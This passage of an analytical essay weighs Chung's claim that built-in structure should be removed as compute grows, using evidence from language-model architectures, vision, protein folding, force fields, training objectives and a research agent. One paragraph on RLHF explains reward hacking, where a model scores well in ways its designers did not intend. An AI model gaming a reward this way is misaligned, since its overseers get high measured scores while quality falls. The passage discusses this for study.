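The comparison by Zhang and colleagues comes closest to directly testing Chung's example, because they measured how each design improves with compute. They trained models from 150 million to 8 billion parameters on 1.6 trillion tokens. In training, the decoder-only models predicted every token in sequences of 2,048, while the encoder-decoders read the first 1,024 tokens and predicted the rest. They tested both designs on predicting the second half of a text from the first.

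With the same number of parameters, the decoder-only models predicted better than the encoder-decoders but took about twice as much compute to train. Plotted against compute, the two curves nearly coincide, and their scaling exponents are similar. The best encoder-decoder results were slightly ahead at low compute budgets, and the best decoder-only results were slightly ahead at higher ones.

That looks like the crossover point in Chung's graph, but the results don't match the rest of the graph. The encoder-decoder did not level off, and the gap between the designs narrowed again as compute grew.

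The training objectives also differed. The encoder-decoder read half of each text as input and got no training signal from that half, so it learned from 0.8 trillion target tokens, while the decoder-only model learned from 1.6 trillion. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this explains the decoder-only model's lead. They didn't train a decoder-only model on the encoder-decoder's objective, though doing so would have helped separate the effect of the objective from that of the architecture.

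Before instruction tuning, the decoder-only models were also far better at following prompts. At 8 billion parameters they scored 31.1 without worked examples, against 20.0 for the encoder-decoder. After tuning, the two scored about the same, as the table shows. The encoder-decoder needed less compute to run and gave the best quality for a given amount of compute per use, even after the decoder-only models were given bidirectional attention. It also did better on texts much longer than those it had trained on, though it was often worse on texts under 4,000 tokens.

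T5Gemma shows a larger advantage after instruction tuning. Its encoder-decoders scored 46.1 and 64.5, against 39.0 and 59.6 for the Gemma 2 models they came from. The encoder-decoders need about the same compute per use, but they have twice as many parameters and so need more memory. They also had extra training. To test whether that explained the advantage, Zhang and colleagues trained the smaller Gemma 2 on another 6 trillion tokens. This raised its pretraining score to 48.6, still below T5Gemma's 49.7. They report no such test after instruction tuning.

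The successor models allow a comparison closer to current practice. After pretraining, the largest T5Gemma 2 scored slightly below Gemma 3 on reasoning and factual questions (60.8 against 62.4) and well above it on long texts (57.1 against 50.7).

### Why decoder-only models won

Zhang and colleagues attribute the field's move to decoder-only models mostly to GPT's success rather than to any failure of the encoder-decoder. The timing supports them, since the field had largely moved before anyone compared how the two designs scale. But GPT succeeded partly for technical reasons. Decoder-only models work better straight after pretraining, which mattered a great deal when people used models mainly by prompting them, and they make it easy to reuse stored vectors in a chat.

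Decoder-only models are also simpler to train. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, next-token prediction drew a training signal from every token. Splitting the text into input and output drew a signal from half the tokens, and span corruption from about 18 percent. Alexander and colleagues tested how much this matters by designing a two-stack model that learns from every token. At 100 million parameters, its loss was about 0.2 higher than a decoder-only model's, while the loss of an encoder-decoder trained with span corruption was about 0.7 higher. These models are tiny, and the new design differs from the encoder-decoder in other ways, but a sparse training signal seems to account for much of the encoder-decoder's disadvantage.

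A decoder-only model can learn from every token because the text isn't divided into input and output. One could credit this to Chung's principle, but the mechanism differs from the one in his graph, where structure limits what a model can eventually learn. An encoder-decoder that wastes half its training signal can still reach the same quality with more compute. The similar scaling exponents fit this explanation better than they fit a limit on what the model can learn.

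The experiments also suggest a different order of work from the one Chung recommends. The smaller T5Gemma scored 49.7 after pretraining when it started from a decoder-only model, but 47.1 when the team trained the same encoder-decoder from scratch on 8 trillion tokens. Wang and colleagues found it most efficient to pretrain a causal model first and then convert it to bidirectional attention with some further training. In both cases, researchers did the compute-intensive general training with little structure, then added structure for the tasks where it helped.

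## The principle applied to symmetries, training objectives and AI agents

During the questions recorded in Wei and Chung, an audience member asked about the invariances that vision researchers build into their models. A model has an *invariance* if some change to the input leaves its output the same, as when a classifier still outputs "cat" after the cat moves to the left of the photo. It has an *equivariance* if the output changes along with the input. When a molecule rotates, the forces that an equivariant model predicts on its atoms rotate too. Convolution gives a network equivariance to shifts because it applies the same pattern detectors everywhere in the image.

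Chung said he didn't really like such assumptions, because they come from how people think they see. He thinks the assumption in convolutional networks is now "hurting" them by keeping them from learning something more general. Machines may learn to see in a completely different way from people, and he doesn't consider that a problem.

Sutton's 2019 essay can be cited both for and against building in symmetries. Sutton praises modern vision networks for using "only the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances", where earlier researchers had programmed a search for edges or cylinders. But he also lists symmetries among the simple ideas that researchers should stop building in. Five years later, Chung used those vision networks as an example of too much structure.

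### Images

Dropping convolution helped at first. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut each image into square patches, turned each patch into a vector and gave the vectors to an ordinary transformer as if they were words. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into patches of 16 by 16, becomes a sequence of 196 vectors. Apart from the division into patches, this *vision transformer* has almost no built-in information about which parts of an image are neighbours, so it has to learn this.

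The vision transformer was a few percentage points less accurate than convolutional networks of similar size when trained only on ImageNet, a set of 1.3 million labelled photos. When trained on 14 to 300 million images, it matched or beat them. The largest vision transformer scored 88.55 percent on ImageNet, against 87.54 percent for a large convolutional network pretrained on the same 300 million images, and needed about a quarter of the chip time. This resembles Chung's graph, though the amount of data grew as well as compute.

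Vision transformers didn't keep their lead over convolutional networks. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) objected that many earlier comparisons had used weak convolutional networks. They trained a stronger family, the NFNets, on about 4 billion labelled images. The best reached 90.4 percent accuracy on ImageNet after about 110,000 core-hours of pretraining on Google's TPU-v4 chips. By their estimate, one vision transformer would need 120,000 core-hours to reach 90.2 percent, and a larger one would need 280,000 to reach 90.45 percent.

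The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the vision transformer scores come from other papers, with a slightly different training set, and the NFNets were designed to run well on that chip. Still, there is little sign that convolution did any harm. Smith and colleagues say their result "reinforces the bitter lesson", because compute and data mattered more than the choice between two sensible designs. That supports Sutton's point about compute but not Chung's about removing structure. Chung may have a better case outside image classification, since Smith and colleagues grant that transformers make it easier to use similar components for images and other kinds of data.

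### Proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. AlphaFold2, the best-known program for predicting this shape, has a lot of biology built in. It compares the chain with those of related proteins and keeps a vector for every pair of amino acids. It updates these vectors in triangles of amino acids A, B and C, so that its information about A and C is consistent with its information about the other two pairs.

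*SimpleFold* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) leaves all of this out and uses general-purpose transformer layers. In training, the researchers mix the true atom positions x with random noise ε to get a noisy structure, tx + (1 − t)ε, where t runs from 0 to 1. The network learns to predict x − ε, the direction from the noise to the true structure. To fold a new protein, the model starts with pure noise and follows the predicted direction in small steps. It has no built-in rotational symmetry and instead learns the symmetry from training structures that the researchers rotate at random.

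The table gives average scores on two benchmarks for similarity to the true overall shape, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Model | CAMEO22 | CASP14 (harder) |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold2 | 0.863 | 0.845 |
| RoseTTAFold2 | 0.864 | 0.802 |
| ESMFold | 0.853 | 0.701 |
| SimpleFold, 3 billion parameters | 0.837 | 0.720 |
| SimpleFold, 100 million parameters | 0.803 | 0.611 |

ESMFold uses a language model trained on protein sequences instead of comparing the protein with related ones, but it keeps the pair vectors. SimpleFold does slightly better than ESMFold on the harder benchmark and slightly worse on the easier one. It is well behind AlphaFold2 on the harder benchmark, and there's little sign that scale alone will close the gap. Increasing the model from 1.6 to 3 billion parameters and training it on more than four times as many structures raised the score only from 0.712 to 0.720.

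SimpleFold also depends heavily on the models it is meant to replace. Only about 160,000 of the 8.7 million structures used to train its largest version came from experiments; the rest were predicted by the AlphaFold and ESM programs. SimpleFold reads each sequence through a separate, already trained protein language model with 3 billion parameters. So the biology that Wang, Lu and colleagues took out of the architecture came back partly through the data. The reverse happened in chess, where Stockfish, a specialised model, learned from Leela, a general one. The experiment shows that a general network can learn to fold proteins fairly well once specialised networks have produced enough examples, but not whether it could have learned this from the experimental structures alone.

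### Forces between atoms

The best evidence against removing structure comes from chemistry. In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) trained four neural network architectures on 34 million examples to predict a molecule's energy and the force on each of its atoms. Accurate quantum calculations of these quantities are slow, so chemists would like networks to replace them. All four architectures pass messages between nearby atoms, but they differ in how much geometry is built into them.

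| Architecture | Built-in geometry | Scaling exponent | Cut in error from ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain message passing | No rotational symmetry | 0.142 | 28% |
| EGNN | Symmetry, using vectors | 0.173 | 33% |
| GemNet-OC | Symmetry, using distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.255 | 44% |
| eSEN | Symmetry, using more detailed directional features | 0.403 | 60% |

The percentages follow from the exponents because Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found that the error floor was close to zero. On the fitted curves, GemNet-OC is more accurate than eSEN below about 10¹⁶ operations, and eSEN is more accurate above that. This is the reverse of Chung's graph, since the more elaborate design is better after the crossover point. The pattern also holds for training time, which matters because equivariant networks use graphics chips less efficiently.

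Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also tried to teach the plain model the symmetry by penalizing wrong predictions on five randomly rotated copies of each molecule. Training then took six times as much compute, and the compute exponent didn't change. In another test, they trained 100 times on the same 1 percent of the data. Randomly rotating the molecules kept the plain model from overfitting, but the gap between it and eSEN kept growing with compute.

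Symmetry probably explains only part of the gain. EGNN, GemNet-OC and eSEN all respect rotations, yet their exponents run from 0.173 to 0.403, a much wider spread than the gap between EGNN and the plain model. Most of the gain seems to come from richer geometric features, a different kind of structure. The experiments were also small, with each model limited to what fits on one graphics chip. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh left out ordinary transformers, the obvious rival, because training became unstable when they scaled them up.

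Another team did get a transformer to work with TransIP, described in *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance* (2025). Its training objective encourages its internal vectors to behave equivariantly while the architecture stays general. TransIP improved more with scale than transformers that learned only from rotated examples. *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (2026) still treats whether to build symmetry in or learn it as an open question. It notes that the efficiency gains from equivariance often disappear after controlling for the parameters that equivariance adds. This objection has less force against Ngo and Ravanbakhsh, who compared their models at equal compute.

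### When a symmetry is exact

Danilo Rezende of DeepMind, quoted in Michael Nielsen's notes on Sutton's essay, thinks the essay's lesson holds more strongly in fields where experts know little or can't easily put what they know into mathematics. That might explain why structure would keep helping with molecules even though hand-written rules failed in speech recognition. Nielsen also quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer, who mentions problems in particle physics that are nearly hopeless for standard deep learning but become workable with symmetries built in.

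Chung's argument depends on structure ruling out something that a larger model could have used. A phoneme rule rules out something useful whenever a speaker breaks it. Shift equivariance in vision might too, since a patch of blue at the top of a photo is more likely to be sky than one at the bottom. But an isolated molecule has the same energy whichever way it faces. Restricting a network to functions with this property excludes only wrong answers, so the constraint can't by itself raise the error floor. Similarly, to take an example from Nielsen, nobody trains a neural network to be a pocket calculator, because we already know the rules of arithmetic exactly.

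Building a symmetry into a model can be a mistake even when the symmetry is an exact law. The operations that enforce it may be slow or hard to train, and designers may apply it where it doesn't hold. An external electric field, for instance, gives space a preferred direction, so a molecule's energy depends on which way it faces. No good theory explains why symmetry would change the scaling exponent, either. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh point out that a molecule of n atoms has about 3n degrees of freedom and rotation accounts for only three of them, which seems too few to explain such a large effect.

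### Is architecture the bottleneck?

An audience member asked Chung which structure he would most like to remove now. He answered that the bottleneck was the training objective, not the architecture. That answer fits a bit awkwardly with the lecture, whose main example is a change of architecture.

His evidence was the study of about 60 modifications, *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang, Chung and colleagues, 2021). Its main table lists about 50 variants of an encoder-decoder with 223 million parameters. Most brought no meaningful improvement, but their results varied widely. The unmodified model ended pretraining with a loss of 1.838. A better activation function, the operation inside each layer that makes the network nonlinear, lowered the loss to 1.789, and a mixture-of-experts design lowered it to 1.758. Replacing attention with lightweight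 convolution raised it to 1.989, and sharing parameters between layers raised it to 2.164.

The study shows that the standard transformer is hard to improve and that changes can easily make it worse. Since all the variants were roughly the same scale, it can't show which would improve fastest with more compute.

*Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with 19 newer modifications of a decoder-only model with 1.2 billion parameters. Only two gave clear gains, of 0.9 and 0.7 percentage points on a set of benchmarks, and one of them failed to train at 3 billion parameters. Five were clearly harmful. The worst replaced the usual normalisation that makes a token's attention weights add up to 1. Its pretraining loss was only 2.4 percent higher than the baseline's, but its benchmark score was 16 points lower. These results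 support Chung's view of small changes to the transformer. They also give some reason to look at the training objective, because two models with nearly the same loss can differ greatly in what they can do.

### The poem with one correct text

Chung had in mind the objective of *maximum likelihood*, which trains a model to give the highest possible probability to the text in its training data. Since probabilities add up to 1, raising the probability of one text lowers that of others. Chung considers this reasonable when a question has one right answer. But if someone asks for a poem, the method treats one poem as correct and every other poem as wrong.

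Suppose five poems would be equally good and the model gives each a probability of 0.2. If the training data has only one of them, the loss is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. Training can lower the loss only by taking probability away from the other four, and at a loss of zero the model would always write the poem in the data.

The objection is weaker when the data has many answers to similar requests. If all five poems appeared equally often, giving each a probability of 0.2 would minimize the average loss, so maximum likelihood doesn't necessarily reduce variety. Its more serious problem is that it doesn't account for quality. Bad poems get probability in proportion to how often people write them, and the objective doesn't favor an excellent poem that isn't in the data over gibberish.

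Chung's alternative was to learn the objective too. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which ones they prefer. The language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Many different poems can get a high score, and no designer has to write down what makes a poem good. Chung called this "a lot less structure". He added that RLHF wasn't very scalable, but thought it had shown that a learned objective could work.

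Chung didn't say what stops it from scaling. One likely limit is the supply of careful human judgments. Another is *reward hacking*, in which a model finds ways to score well that its designers didn't want. If the raters preferred longer poems, the reward model may learn to give longer poems higher scores, and the language model will then write long poems whether or not they are better. More compute can make this worse, because a more thorough search for high scores also finds more of the reward model's mistakes. Chung's graph can't show this problem, because the measured score can go up while the quality goes down.

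Games avoid the problem because the rules determine who has won. Nielsen contrasts Deep Blue, the program that beat Kasparov, with DeepMind's AlphaZero. Deep Blue judged positions by about 8,000 features, many of them based on expert knowledge. One feature gave a rook partial credit for a file blocked by a certain kind of pawn, and it was critical in a game of the 1997 match. So Sutton's best-known example of search succeeding also depended partly on chess knowledge. AlphaZero started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. Nielsen guesses that the same approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997, as one would expect from Chung's graph. But a poem has no final score, so AlphaZero's success is little evidence of how well a learned reward can work.

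### Sutton on language models

Sutton's objection to language models goes further than Chung's. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he calls them both a positive and a negative example of the bitter lesson. They made it possible to use enormous amounts of computation, but they learn from text that people wrote, and the internet is finite. On this view, human text is a kind of built-in knowledge that helps for a while and then limits the system. A reward model trained on human preferences has a similar weakness.

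He also complains that language models stop learning once people start using them, since "the weights never change". He and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning from the results of their own actions. They reject synthetic data as a way around the shortage of text, because people still have to decide which synthetic data is good. When the interviewer Sonya Huang brought up self-driving cars trained mostly in simulation, Javed replied that engineers had to build the simulator and keep correcting it. That's true, but it shows only that the method needs engineers' work, not that it has stopped working.

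Sutton's proposed solution has to deal with *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a network loses old knowledge when it trains on new examples. He would give every weight its own learning speed, so that most barely change, and keep adding new units with random weights. He hopes to have this working well within a couple of years. It's still a research plan, so it has no scaling curve to compare with those of language models.

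He is also less opposed to prior knowledge than his reputation suggests. He says there is nothing wrong with it in principle, and that the conflict comes from researchers who are fond of what people already know and neglect learning. His view is therefore fairly close to Chung's.

### A research agent

Software developers have applied Chung's advice to programs built on top of finished models. The developer Lance Martin describes doing so with open-deep-research, a program that searches the web and writes reports. He had found in 2023 that *agents*, in which a language model decides which tools to call and when, were too unreliable, so in late 2024 he released a fixed workflow. One model call divided the request into report sections, several others researched and wrote the sections in parallel, and the program joined the results. The workflow used no tool calling.

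Within months, models had become much better at calling tools, and developers were adopting MCP, a standard for connecting models to tools, but Martin's program could use neither. It also divided every request into sections, even when that didn't suit the question, and the reports were sometimes disjointed because no writer saw the others' sections.

Martin removed the structure in two stages. First he let a group of agents use tools and plan the research flexibly, but each agent still wrote its own section, so the reports stayed disjointed. Then he moved all the writing to a single step at the end. This version scored 43.5 on Deep Research Bench, which put it in the top ten. Martin concludes that developers should know which assumptions about a model's abilities their program contains, recheck them as models improve, and make them easy to remove. He still uses a software framework, but only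 its low-level parts, which he can rearrange easily.

The story fits Chung's advice well, including the assumption that remained after the first clean-up, but it is weak evidence. Martin gives no score for the earlier versions, so we can't tell how much either change helped, and the models were improving at the same time. The final program also keeps some structure, since it always finishes the research before it starts to write. A proper test would run both the old workflow and the new agent with an older and a newer model. Chung's principle predicts that the workflow would do better with the older model and the agent with the newer one. If the agent did better with both, the workflow would have been a poor design from the start.

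Such a test would cost far less than the architecture comparisons, because nobody would have to train a model. Developers can rerun it whenever a new model comes out, so Chung's advice is much easier to follow here than in pretraining.
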